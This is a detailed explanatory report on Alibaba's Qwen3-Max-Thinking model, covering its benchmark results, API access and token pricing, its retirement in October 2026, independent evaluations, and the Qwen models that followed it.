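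Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, reached 54.0 on April 20, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* on There's AI For That. The site doesn't label this as a score with tools, but it almost certainly is, since Kimi K2.5 had scored only 30.1 without them three months earlier.

Heavy mode's 58.3 remained the top score longer, apparently until April. LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 58.4. The site There's An AI For That dates Muse Spark to April 8 but gives it 42.8, so the 58.4 probably includes tools or extra computation. LLM Stats lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2 and ranks Claude Mythos Preview first among 74 models at 64.7.

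Mythos Preview beat heavy mode by 6.4 points with tools and by 20.3 points without them (56.8 to 36.5), so it depended far less on tools. A model that can answer more questions on its own has less to gain from searching and less opportunity to benefit from a leaked answer key.

An aggregator also listed Claude Opus 5 at 64.7 in September 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates that model to July 24. Mythos Preview also scored 64.7 in Anthropic's documented test, so the aggregator may have mixed up the two models, and its entry is weak evidence that a second model reached that level.

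LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* has more recent entries and records the source of each score. It lists 57.9 from an Anthropic launch on May 28. On October 26 it recorded 60.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at maximum effort, which put DeepSeek fifth, behind a Meta model at 61.0. The DeepSeek score comes from the company's own model card, which also gives 42.7 without tools.

Heavy mode's January score would still have come sixth on that list, between DeepSeek's 60.0 and Anthropic's 57.9. Standard mode, the version customers could use, was more than ten points behind DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't describe its tools in detail either, so part of that difference could come from the tool setup. But its model also led Qwen3-Max-Thinking by 12.5 points without tools.

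## January 2026 onwards: access and prices

Customers could use Qwen3-Max-Thinking only through Alibaba's own service or a reseller. The public used Qwen Chat, and developers called qwen3-max-2026-01-23 through Model Studio. New international Model Studio customers got one million free tokens, valid for 90 days.

### One name, two modes

The January snapshot has a thinking and a non-thinking mode, which share one API name. Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* (2026) uses "Qwen3-Max-Thinking" only for the thinking mode, which developers turn on by setting enable_thinking to true. With thinking off, the snapshot works as an ordinary chat model, and Alibaba's January benchmark scores do not apply.

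The text-only model has a context window of 262,144 tokens, which Artificial Analysis estimates is about 384 A4 pages. The prompt can use up to 258,048 tokens, the reasoning up to 81,920 and the answer up to 32,768. The prompt and response share the window, as Vercel notes, so a prompt of the maximum length leaves only 4,096 tokens for the reasoning and answer together.

Developers could also use the shorter name qwen3-max, an alias for whichever snapshot Alibaba currently recommends. The alias had looser request limits, but Alibaba could change the model behind it. In February 2026 it pointed to the January snapshot in the international and mainland Chinese services, but to the September 2025 version, which cannot reason, in the service Alibaba calls "Global". The name qwen-max pointed to a much older model.

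### Working with OpenAI's and Anthropic's software

Model Studio accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch a program written for GPT-5.2 by changing the server address, the key and the model name. It also accepts Anthropic's format, which lets the model run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Alibaba Cloud published a short script that connects Claude Code to its server and sets the January snapshot as both the main model and the "small fast model" for minor jobs. A developer who copies the script pays the flagship price for the minor jobs too.

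The script and the Python sample in the same post use different servers. Only the Python sample's address is marked as international, so customers outside China should check which service their key belongs to.

This compatibility covers only the message format. Anthropic designed Claude Code around its own models, so another model may handle its instructions and tools less well.

### Prices that rise with the length of the prompt

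Alibaba charges separately for input and output tokens, and both prices depend on how long the input is. These are the international prices per million tokens:

| Input tokens in the request | Input price | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $1.20 | $6 |
| 32K to 128K | $2.40 | $12 |
| 128K to 252K | $3 | $15 |

The last tier ends at the maximum input, which Artificial Analysis rounds up to 256K. The output price covers reasoning and is the same with thinking on or off. Alibaba's cheaper Qwen-Plus, by contrast, cost $1.20 per million output tokens without thinking and $4 with it at the time.

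According to Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, the higher price applies to the whole request, not just to the tokens above the limit. A request with 32,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs about $0.098. The same request with 33,000 input tokens costs $0.199, about twice as much.

### Cheaper than GPT-5.2 for short prompts only

VentureBeat lists GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. For a request with 20,000 tokens in and 10,000 out, the two bills are:

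Qwen: 20,000 × $1.20/million + 10,000 × $6/million = $0.024 + $0.060 = $0.084

GPT-5.2: 20,000 × $1.75/million + 10,000 × $14/million = $0.035 + $0.140 = $0.175

Qwen costs less than half as much. With 100,000 tokens in and the same output, the order reverses:

Qwen: 100,000 × $2.40/million + 10,000 × $12/million = $0.240 + $0.120 = $0.360

GPT-5.2: 100,000 × $1.75/million + 10,000 × $14/million = $0.175 + $0.140 = $0.315

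The table adds a longer request and two other rivals, at the prices VentureBeat gives. Every request has 10,000 output tokens.

| Model | 20,000 tokens in | 100,000 tokens in | 180,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | $0.084 | $0.360 | $0.690 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.175 | $0.315 | $0.455 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.160 | $0.320 | $0.480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.350 | $0.750 | $1.150 |

At equal token counts, Qwen costs less than GPT-5.2 for inputs below 32K tokens, where both its input and output prices are lower, and more for inputs above 128K, where both are higher. Between 32K and 128K, Qwen's input price is higher and its output price is lower, so it costs less only if the output is at least about a third as long as the input. Summaries of long documents and answers to questions about them are rarely that long. Claude Opus 4.5 costs more than Qwen in all three ranges.

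VentureBeat's comparison adds the price of a million input tokens to that of a million output tokens, giving $7.20 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and $15.75 for GPT-5.2. The article notes that the Qwen prices are for prompts of up to 32K tokens but omits the two higher tiers, although it lists short and long prompts separately for Gemini 3 Pro. By the same method, Qwen's middle tier costs $14.40, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro at $14, and its top tier costs $18, more than GPT-5.2 and the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

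The sum also assumes equal amounts of input and output, which suits a short question with a long chain of reasoning but not a long document with a short answer. Qwen was not the cheapest Chinese model either. VentureBeat lists DeepSeek's reasoning model, V3.2-Exp, at $0.28 and $0.42, so the 20,000-token request would cost about one cent.

### Reasoning, searches and repeated text

The bill also depends on how many tokens the model writes, which the customer can't know in advance. A one-word answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs six cents in the lowest tier. In Artificial Analysis' tests, reasoning made up about 92 percent of the tokens the model wrote, so it would have made up about the same share of a customer's output charges.

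In the 20,000-token example, Qwen could write about 25,000 tokens before it cost as much as GPT-5.2 writing 10,000. Whether it stays below that limit depends on the task, so a developer choosing between the two can run both on a sample of real requests and compare the total costs.

At launch, Alibaba charged an extra $10 per 1,000 calls for web search. The price was the same for both of its multi-round search strategies, though Alibaba marked the more thorough one, agent_max, as a limited-time offer. The web extractor and code interpreter were free for a limited time. Five searches would add five cents to the $0.084 request, an increase of about 60 percent.

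The retrieved text can also push a request into the next price tier. A request with a 25,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer costs $0.09. If five searches return 2,000 tokens each and Alibaba counts them all in one request, the input reaches 35,000 tokens. The tokens then cost $0.204 and the searches $0.05, for a total of $0.254, nearly three times as much.

The same problem is larger for agents, because the software usually resends the whole conversation at every step. If an agent works for ten steps, writes 2,000 tokens in each, and its input grows evenly from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the input totals 550,000 tokens, most of them repeats. At full price the job costs $1.45 with Qwen and $1.24 with GPT-5.2, although Qwen is cheaper for the first three steps.

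Caching reduces this cost. The provider keeps the processed form of text it has already seen and charges less when a later request starts with the same text. Alibaba offered two kinds of caching for qwen3-max, according to a third-party copy of Alibaba Cloud's price details from June 2026. With implicit caching, which is automatic, repeated input cost $0.24 per million tokens in the lowest tier, a fifth of the normal price. With explicit caching, the customer chose what to store and paid $1.50 per million tokens to store it, then $0.12 per million each time it was reused. Even with a single reuse, this cost less than sending the text twice at the normal price.

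If every repeated token in the ten-step job qualified for the implicit discount, the cost with Qwen would fall from $1.45 to about $0.62. OpenAI also discounts repeated input, so caching doesn't by itself make Qwen cheaper. The Qwen discount may not have applied to the dated snapshot, qwen3-max-2026-01-23. Alibaba's February list mentions caching for the alias but not for the snapshot, although Vercel and LLM Gateway's *Qwen3 Max 2026-01-23* both give cached prices for the January model.

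Customers who could wait for their answers could also save money with batch jobs, which Alibaba processes when it has capacity. The June price details list input for these jobs at half price. Under Alibaba's current rules, customers can't combine the batch and cache discounts.

### Mainland prices and later discounts

Alibaba charged much less in mainland China. The February list gives these prices per million tokens, already converted into dollars:

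| Input tokens in the request | Mainland input price | Mainland output price | Input price as a share of the international one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32K | $0.359 | $1.434 | 30% |
| 32K to 128K | $0.574 | $2.294 | 24% |
| 128K to 252K | $1.004 | $4.014 | 33% |

At these rates, the two example requests would cost about $0.022 and $0.080, and Qwen would be cheaper than GPT-5.2 at any length. In mainland China, the January snapshot was 53 to 60 percent cheaper than the September one, while international customers paid the same for both.

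Mainland and international prices were unchanged in Alibaba Cloud's April 1 price list. Alibaba Cloud did cut the "Global" service's price sharply, to the mainland level, but qwen3-max there was still the September model. Global customers who requested the same model by its dated name, qwen3-max-2025-09-23, paid $0.861 for input instead of $0.359.

International customers could get discounts from resellers. LLM Gateway took 20 percent off every tier. OpenRouter's *Qwen*, a listing created on February 9, started at $1.20 and $6, but another copy of the page lists starting prices of $0.78 and $3.90, 35 percent less. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University opened the model to staff and students on March 1, charging 0.359 credits per 1,000 input tokens and 1.434 per 1,000 output tokens (PolyU, 2026). The digits match the mainland prices, which suggests that the university bought access on the mainland.

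### Where customers could use it

Alibaba let customers choose where it stored their data and ran the model. In February, the January snapshot was available under two of these options. The international service stored data in Singapore and could run the model anywhere except mainland China, while the mainland service kept data and computation in China. By April, Alibaba had added services that kept both inside the European Union or Hong Kong, at the international price. Its service that kept both in the United States offered only smaller models.

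Customers who bought access through an American reseller still depended on Alibaba, because the weights were closed and no other company could run the model independently. Vercel lists a single provider, based in China, whose terms apply to every user. VentureBeat warned that American companies with strict national security requirements might be wary of a Chinese model, but it did not name any law against using it.

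### Retirement in October 2026

Alibaba said in its model list that it typically keeps a snapshot for one month after the next one appears. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* sets a longer notice period of at least three months for retiring stable models. New users lose access on the day of the announcement, and existing customers may be allowed fewer and fewer requests. When service ends, every call to the model fails.

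The policy page records a batch of retirements on October 10, 2026, but does not name the models, which are listed in separate notices. Resellers' pages supply most of the missing information. OpenRouter gave October 9 as the end date for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and advised customers to move to the September version of Qwen3.8-Max. The one-day difference may be due to time zones. EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3 Max Preview* gives October 10 for the related preview model, and the company had listed September 8 for the alias qwen3-max. Alibaba's current price list no longer includes qwen3-max or its January snapshot.

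Alibaba most likely shut the snapshot down on October 10, about eight and a half months after its release. If it followed its own policy, new customers had lost access by July 10. Vercel still listed the model in December at $1.20 and $6, but that doesn't mean requests still worked.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a closed model, so once Alibaba stops serving the January snapshot, nobody outside the company will be able to rerun the 19 benchmarks on it. The only independent evidence will be what testers recorded while it was available. Retirement matters less for an open model such as DeepSeek V3.2, because anyone who kept a copy can still run it and repeat its tests.

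## From late January 2026: what independent tests found

The testing firm Artificial Analysis published its results for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on January 29, 2026, three days after the release. The model scored 40 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. It tied with MiniMax-M2.1, from another Chinese company, and was seven points behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The American models in Alibaba's comparison scored higher still. The Decoder gives their scores on the same version of the index, 4.0, in an article on the near-tie at the top. The table also shows results from two of the ten tests, and a dash marks a missing figure.

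| Model | Intelligence Index 4.0 | GDPval-AA, office work | AA-Omniscience, factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, xhigh effort | 50 | 1442 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 1403 (without thinking) | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | – | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 1316 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 1186 | −23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 1192 | – |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 1170 | −34 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40 | 1074 | −30 |

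Artificial Analysis did not give a snapshot date, but the finished model on sale at the time was qwen3-max-2026-01-23.

According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the firm estimates the index's 95 percent margin of error at less than one point either way, based on repeated runs of some models. The ten-point gap to GPT-5.2 is far larger. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests* lists GPT-5.2 at 51 instead of 50, which makes no real difference. The two-point deficit to DeepSeek V3.2 is small but surprising, because Alibaba's table has Qwen3-Max-Thinking ahead of DeepSeek on 17 of 19 benchmarks.

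### Ten tests, half of them missing from Alibaba's table

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026 because the best models had nearly mastered some of the older tests. The new version dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, and the top score fell from 73 to 50. Alibaba's table, published the same month, still included MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench.

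Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* lists the ten tests in version 4.0.

| Test | What the model has to do | In Alibaba's January table |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Answer very hard expert questions | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | Yes, as "GPQA" |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | Yes |
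| τ²-Bench Telecom | Help simulated phone customers | As part of a larger test |
| GDPval-AA | Produce office documents | No |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete tasks at the command line | No |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | No |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without guessing | No |

The tests fall into four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the index.

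By Alibaba's own figures, its model trailed GPT-5.2 by an average of 3.5 points on the five shared tests and beat DeepSeek on all of them. Unless Artificial Analysis got very different results on those tests, most of the ten-point gap to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's lead over Alibaba's model come from the other five. Alibaba's February figures fit this explanation, since its model scored less than half of what any American rival did on a version of Terminal-Bench.

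The results from Alibaba and Artificial Analysis can therefore both be right. Many of Alibaba's tests covered contest mathematics, competitive programming and exam knowledge, where its model was close to its rivals. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to completing work tasks and to declining to answer rather than guessing, where the model was weaker.

Artificial Analysis also ran HLE without tools and counted only the first answer, so its index has no counterpart to Alibaba's 49.8 with search and code, or to the 58.3 the model reached in heavy mode. However, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, reasoning models may write as many tokens as their maker allows. All models get the same prompts, without worked examples, and the firm uses the maker's recommended sampling settings where there are any.

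Running the firm's whole index cost $2,322 with GPT-5.2, $1,510 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $988 with Gemini 3 Pro. For Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the 86 million output tokens alone would cost at least $516 at Alibaba's lowest price of $6 per million. That is well below GPT-5.2's total, but input tokens and longer prompts would add to it. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* reports that Kimi K2.5 cost $371 in total and scored seven points higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

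### One score that matches and one that doesn't

On IFBench, Artificial Analysis measured 71 percent and Alibaba reported 70.9, the clearest outside confirmation of a figure in Alibaba's table. The model scored just ahead of Kimi K2.5 (70) and GLM-4.7 (68). IFBench leaves little room for disagreement because a program checks whether each answer obeys the instructions. Artificial Analysis's current procedure runs each of 294 prompts five times.

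On HLE without tools, Artificial Analysis measured 26 percent and Alibaba measured 30.2 percent. If both used the 2,158 text questions, the difference is about 90 correct answers. The standard error of the difference is roughly 1.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference either. Artificial Analysis uses only the text questions, and Alibaba researchers got 30.0 when they tested the model on those for a later paper.

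The essay *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.2 at 31.4 percent on HLE, which is also lower than the figure in Alibaba's table.

| Model | Alibaba's table | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 31.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 26 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 22 | 3.1 |

All three models lose three to four points, so Alibaba probably didn't inflate its own score in particular. Qwen3-Max-Thinking trails GPT-5.2 by nearly the same margin in both columns, 5.3 points in one and 5.4 in the other.

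A stricter grader could lower every score in this way. The exam's creators used o3-mini as the grader, while Artificial Analysis used the older GPT-4o until August 2026. It then switched to a newer model for HLE and two other tests, and also updated its customer-service test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that more reliable grading raised scores slightly, while the rankings stayed largely the same. It did not say how much of the increase came from HLE, so the grader may explain only part of the four points.

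The prompt and the length of the reasoning could also affect the score. Artificial Analysis used the exam's original prompts, which ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. Alibaba has not disclosed its settings. To settle the question, a single grader would need to mark the model's original answers from both tests.

### Office work

In GDPval-AA, the office-work test based on OpenAI's GDPval, the model produces finished files such as slides, spreadsheets and reports. Another model then compares two submissions for the same task without knowing which models made them.

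On the usual Elo scale, the probability that the judge prefers A's work to B's is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The formula matches the firm's own example, in which Kimi K2.5's first rating of 1309 implies a 66 percent win rate against GLM-4.7. By the same calculation, Qwen3-Max-Thinking would lose about 83 percent of the judge's comparisons with GPT-5.2, 79 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, 70 percent with Kimi K2.5 and 52 percent with DeepSeek V3.2. It would win 63 percent of its comparisons with MiniMax-M2.1.

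These percentages are approximate. The ratings of GPT-5.2 and Claude date from earlier in January, and ratings can shift as more models enter the comparison. Kimi K2.5's rating rose from 1309 to 1316 in two days.

The GDPval-AA result is almost the reverse of the one on Arena-Hard v2, Alibaba's best benchmark. A rough conversion of the Arena-Hard scores suggests that the judge would prefer Qwen3-Max-Thinking's answer to GPT-5.2's in 69 percent of comparisons. Both tests use a language model as judge, so that alone can't explain the contrast. The tasks are very different, however. Arena-Hard requires one written answer, while GDPval-AA requires many steps with tools and a usable file, so a model that writes answers graders like may still struggle to finish the longer tasks.

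The judge in January was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which could have favoured work in its own style. Any such bias was too small to put Gemini 3 Pro ahead of Kimi K2.5. Artificial Analysis replaced the judge with a panel of three models in June 2026.

### No blind votes on Arena

Blind human votes on Arena, the public site formerly called LMArena, would be the natural check on the Arena-Hard result.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the Qwen3-Max preview on September 8, 2025, and the official September version on September 30. It has no entry for Qwen3-Max-Thinking up to October 26, 2026, about two weeks after Alibaba most likely retired the January snapshot. Arena added the rival GPT-5.2 at high effort to its web development leaderboard on the day of the model's release and to its text leaderboard five days later. It added Kimi K2.5, another rival, to the text leaderboard on the day that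 model came out.

The changelog gives no reason for the omission. As a result, Qwen3-Max-Thinking has no Arena score or error range to compare with its 90.2 on Arena-Hard, so that lead is based on a language model's judgment. The votes for the September version can't replace the missing votes, because that version had no reasoning mode.

Human votes have biases too. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session and found that these votes favoured the answer on the left. It adjusted its statistical model to remove the effect.

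### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Qwen3-Max-Thinking did particularly badly on AA-Omniscience. In January 2026 the test had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The scoring rule discourages guessing:

score = percentage of right answers − percentage of wrong answers

A model neither gains nor loses points when it declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43 percent of the questions right. Of the remaining 57 percent, it answered 58 percent incorrectly, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, and declined the rest. Its wrong answers therefore made up about 33 percent of the test, and its score was 43 − 33 = 10.

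Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 13. It answered 54 percent of the questions correctly, although it guessed more often, with a hallucination rate of 88 percent.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of −34 means it gave 34 more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. It got at most 33 percent right, since 33 right and 67 wrong add up to all 100 questions. If it got 28 percent right, for example, it got 62 percent wrong and declined 10 percent. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, higher than any Chinese model in the table.

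Kimi K2.5's results show how much declining to answer can help a model's score. Its score of −11 and hallucination rate of 64 percent imply that it answered about 32 percent of questions correctly and 43 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer 24 percent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 23 points lower, and its share of correct answers may have been nearly as high as Kimi K2.5's or much lower.

AA-Omniscience also affects the overall index, in which its accuracy and hallucination rate each count for 6.25 percent. With the illustrative split of 28 right, 62 wrong and 10 declined, the test would account for about 2.7 points of the nine-point gap between Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5.

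Artificial Analysis lists the current version of AA-Omniscience as a test without tools, and the January version probably worked the same way, so this result doesn't refute Alibaba's claim that search reduces hallucinations. The result does suggest that users should be careful with factual answers when search is off.

### How far the model could count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models on a simple counting task. They sent each model rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many items each row had. The first row had one item, and each later row had one more. Only the exact number counted as correct. The models had no tools, and each reply could use at most 8,192 tokens.

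The researchers define counting capacity as the length up to which a model returns the exact number more often than not. To find it, they look for the cut that best divides the results, with more than half the replies correct before it and fewer than half correct after it. An occasional error at a shorter length therefore doesn't set the limit.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
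| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 55 | 55 |
| Qwen3-Max | 60 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 620 |

The median for all models was 50, so Qwen3-Max-Thinking was about average. GPT-5.2 with thinking on counted nearly three times as far, and Claude Opus 4.5 more than eleven times as far.

The five-item difference between the two Qwen rows means little, because two runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 percent. The rows may also be the same model. Dai and Fan list both without dates, and the "qwen3-max" row includes results with thinking on, which the September version did not offer. Alibaba at times used that name for the January snapshot.

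Dai and Fan chose this task because no single item contains the total, so the model has to keep track of it. They suggest that long agent tasks may depend on the same ability. Across 24 models, counting capacity correlated with the length of the tasks a model could complete, even after they controlled for general capability. But they did not show that a model needs to count well to work as an agent. Newer models also don't always count further. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 with thinking on, while its successor, Opus 4.7, reached only 156.

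With its code interpreter on, Qwen3-Max-Thinking could use a program to count, but it would first have to copy the row correctly into the program. Dai and Fan tested this kind of copying with two other models, and both began to make mistakes after a little over 400 items.

The paper also shows that a model's pattern of counting errors is distinctive enough to identify it. When Dai and Fan applied the test to a reseller that offered several Claude models, every Claude name they scanned led to the same model. Researchers who buy access through a third party therefore can't always assume that they are testing the model they selected.

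### The gap in months

Epoch AI's composite index also allows a comparison with rival models, but only for the base model. In one table, the September 2025 version of Qwen3-Max scores 145.3, compared with 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, 152.0 for GPT-5.2 and 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The range for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, so there is too little data to place it precisely. Epoch AI's separate page for Qwen3-Max lists 142, so only scores from the same table should be compared.

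These figures were measured without the reasoning training that Alibaba added before January. They give a rough starting point for Qwen3-Max-Thinking but don't show how close it came to GPT-5.2.

Since 2023, American companies have developed every model at the frontier of Epoch's index, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Qwen3-Max roughly fits this pattern. Its central estimate was a little below that of OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and had come out more than five months earlier.

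If the average lag of seven months applied to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, it would have matched the best American models of late June 2025, before GPT-5 appeared. This is an estimate based on other models rather than a measurement of Alibaba's.

### Safety and refusals

Alibaba's release post reports no safety results, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it mistakenly refuses harmless ones, or how well its refusals hold up against attempts to get around them. It also doesn't discuss how the model handles politically sensitive subjects.

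Two new public measures came too late to help much. Arena introduced its Alignment Index on October 8, 2026, two days before the snapshot's likely retirement. It uses real agent sessions to detect problems such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete. Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index on December 1, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It also tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them.

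Artificial Analysis's capability tests show very little about refusals, because providers have little reason to block questions about physics or spreadsheets. The model may lose points if a provider's service does block a question, but the firm considers the overall effect negligible. The results are therefore no guide to how the model would respond to a question about, say, the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

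Results from other Qwen models can't substitute for tests of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, because each version goes through its own later training, which can change what it refuses. A hosted service may also filter questions and answers outside the model, so the same snapshot could behave differently in Qwen Chat and through the API. For a test to be useful, testers would have to report which snapshot and which service they used.

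## February to November 2026: the Qwen models that replaced it

Qwen3-Max-Thinking was Alibaba's newest large model for three weeks, until the company released Qwen3.5 on February 16, 2026. Alibaba then released five Max models by mid-November. A dash marks missing information.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Total / active parameters | Input | Context window | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January 26 | Over 1 trillion / undisclosed | Text | 256K | Closed |
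| Qwen3.5 | February 16 | 397 billion / 17 billion | Text, images, video | 256K, or 1 million in the hosted version | Open |
| Qwen3.5-Max-Preview | After February 16 | – | – | – | Closed |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 20 | – | – | – | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | Undisclosed | Text | 1 million | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 3 | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Text, images, video | 1 million | Open, text only |
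| Qwen4-Max | November 16 | 2.4 trillion / 71 billion | Text, images, video | 1 million | Closed |

### Qwen3.5: smaller, and better with tools

Qwen3.5 has less than 40 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's total parameters, but it scored higher on 28 of the 40 text benchmarks in Alibaba's February table, tied on 3 and scored lower on 9. The largest gains were in agent work and coding, where the older model had been weakest.

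| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8 | 38.3 |
| WideSearch | 57.9 | 74.0 |
| SecCodeBench | 57.5 | 68.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 98.0 | 94.8 |

None of the nine losses exceeds 3.2 points, but they include all five tests of contest mathematics and competitive programming, the area where Qwen3-Max-Thinking came closest to GPT-5.2.

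According to the model card on Hugging Face, the hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, still has adaptive tool use and comes with built-in tools, while people who download the weights have to connect their own tools.

Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* gives the hosted model 147 on Epoch's composite index, five points more than the September version of Qwen3-Max. Both models ranked 13th when they were released, so Alibaba had kept pace with the field but not gained on it. The smaller model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, scored 25 percent on SimpleQA Verified, the test of factual recall, about half of Qwen3-Max's 49 percent.

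### Mixing two kinds of attention

Qwen3.5 is still a mixture of experts. It processes each token with 10 of 512 experts, plus one shared expert that it uses for every token. The Qwen3 design had dropped the shared expert. The bigger change is in attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to earlier ones.

The Qwen3 design uses full attention in every layer, so the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To do this, it stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has read. This key-value cache grows with the text, and the number of comparisons grows faster. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026) explains that doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the work.

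Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. Qwen3.5 uses a version called Gated DeltaNet, which updates the memory S after each token:

S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

In this formula, k is the token's key and v is its value. The term αS is the old memory after fading, and αSk is what that memory returns for the key. The update therefore writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one. Suppose the memory returns 5 for a key of length 1, the new value is 9, and nothing fades (α = 1). The stored value becomes 7 if β = 0.5 and 9 if β = 1.

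A memory of fixed size can't hold every detail of a very long text. Qwen3.5 therefore uses full attention in 15 of its 60 layers, with one such layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers.

The memory saving can be estimated from the model card. Each full-attention layer stores 1,024 numbers per token (a key and a value, each with two groups of 256), which take up 2,048 bytes at two bytes per number. The 45 Gated DeltaNet layers together need about 94 megabytes, however long the text is.

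| Text length in tokens | Memory if all 60 layers used full attention | Memory with Qwen3.5's mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 GB | 0.13 GB |
| 262,144 | 32.2 GB | 8.1 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 122.9 GB | 30.8 GB |

Mixing linear and full-attention layers saves about three-quarters of the memory on a long document, but nothing on a short question. In Qwen3.8-Max, which has the same design, the cache in the full-attention layers still grows with every token. NVIDIA writes that the design keeps memory and computation "bounded" up to a million tokens, which is true only of the linear layers.

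These savings make a million-token window much cheaper to offer, but they don't make a model better at using the text in it. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking both scored 68.7 on AA-LCR, the long-document test. The downloadable Qwen3.5 also needs a mathematical adjustment to handle more than 262,144 tokens, and according to the model card, this adjustment may worsen results on shorter texts.

### Three closed Max models

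Alibaba next entered Qwen3.5-Max-Preview on Arena, a public voting site that never listed Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Alibaba Cloud reported a score of 1,464 and sixth place worldwide, a rank that comes from the leaderboard without style control.

Qwen3.6-Max-Preview followed on April 20, again only as a hosted service. According to crypto.news, it accepted requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, as the January snapshot had. Artificial Analysis later marked Qwen3-Max-Thinking as deprecated and suggested this preview instead.

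Alibaba presented Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud summit in Hangzhou in May, according to Shen's *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips*. It had the million-token window but, like Qwen3-Max-Thinking, handled only text. Customers who needed images could use a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus-Preview. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in The Batch, gives the Max model a score of 56.6 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, just behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

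The model also scored far higher on AA-Omniscience, a factual test that penalises wrong answers, with 14 compared with Qwen3-Max-Thinking's −34 in January. Its hallucination rate was 23 percent, which implies that it answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly, answered 16 percent incorrectly and declined 54 percent. Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't have answered more than 33 percent correctly. If the questions were comparable, most of the gain came from declining to guess, and the newer model may not have known many more facts.

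By then Alibaba was also withholding the weights of a mid-range model, Qwen3.6-Plus, and had begun charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* connects these moves with a change in the Qwen team's leadership and suggests that Alibaba wanted more revenue from its best models. This is the newsletter's inference, not a reason Alibaba gave.

### August: a Max model to download

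Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 and promised to release its weights the following week. The model follows the design of Qwen3.5 but has six times as many parameters. It was the first Max model that outsiders could download.

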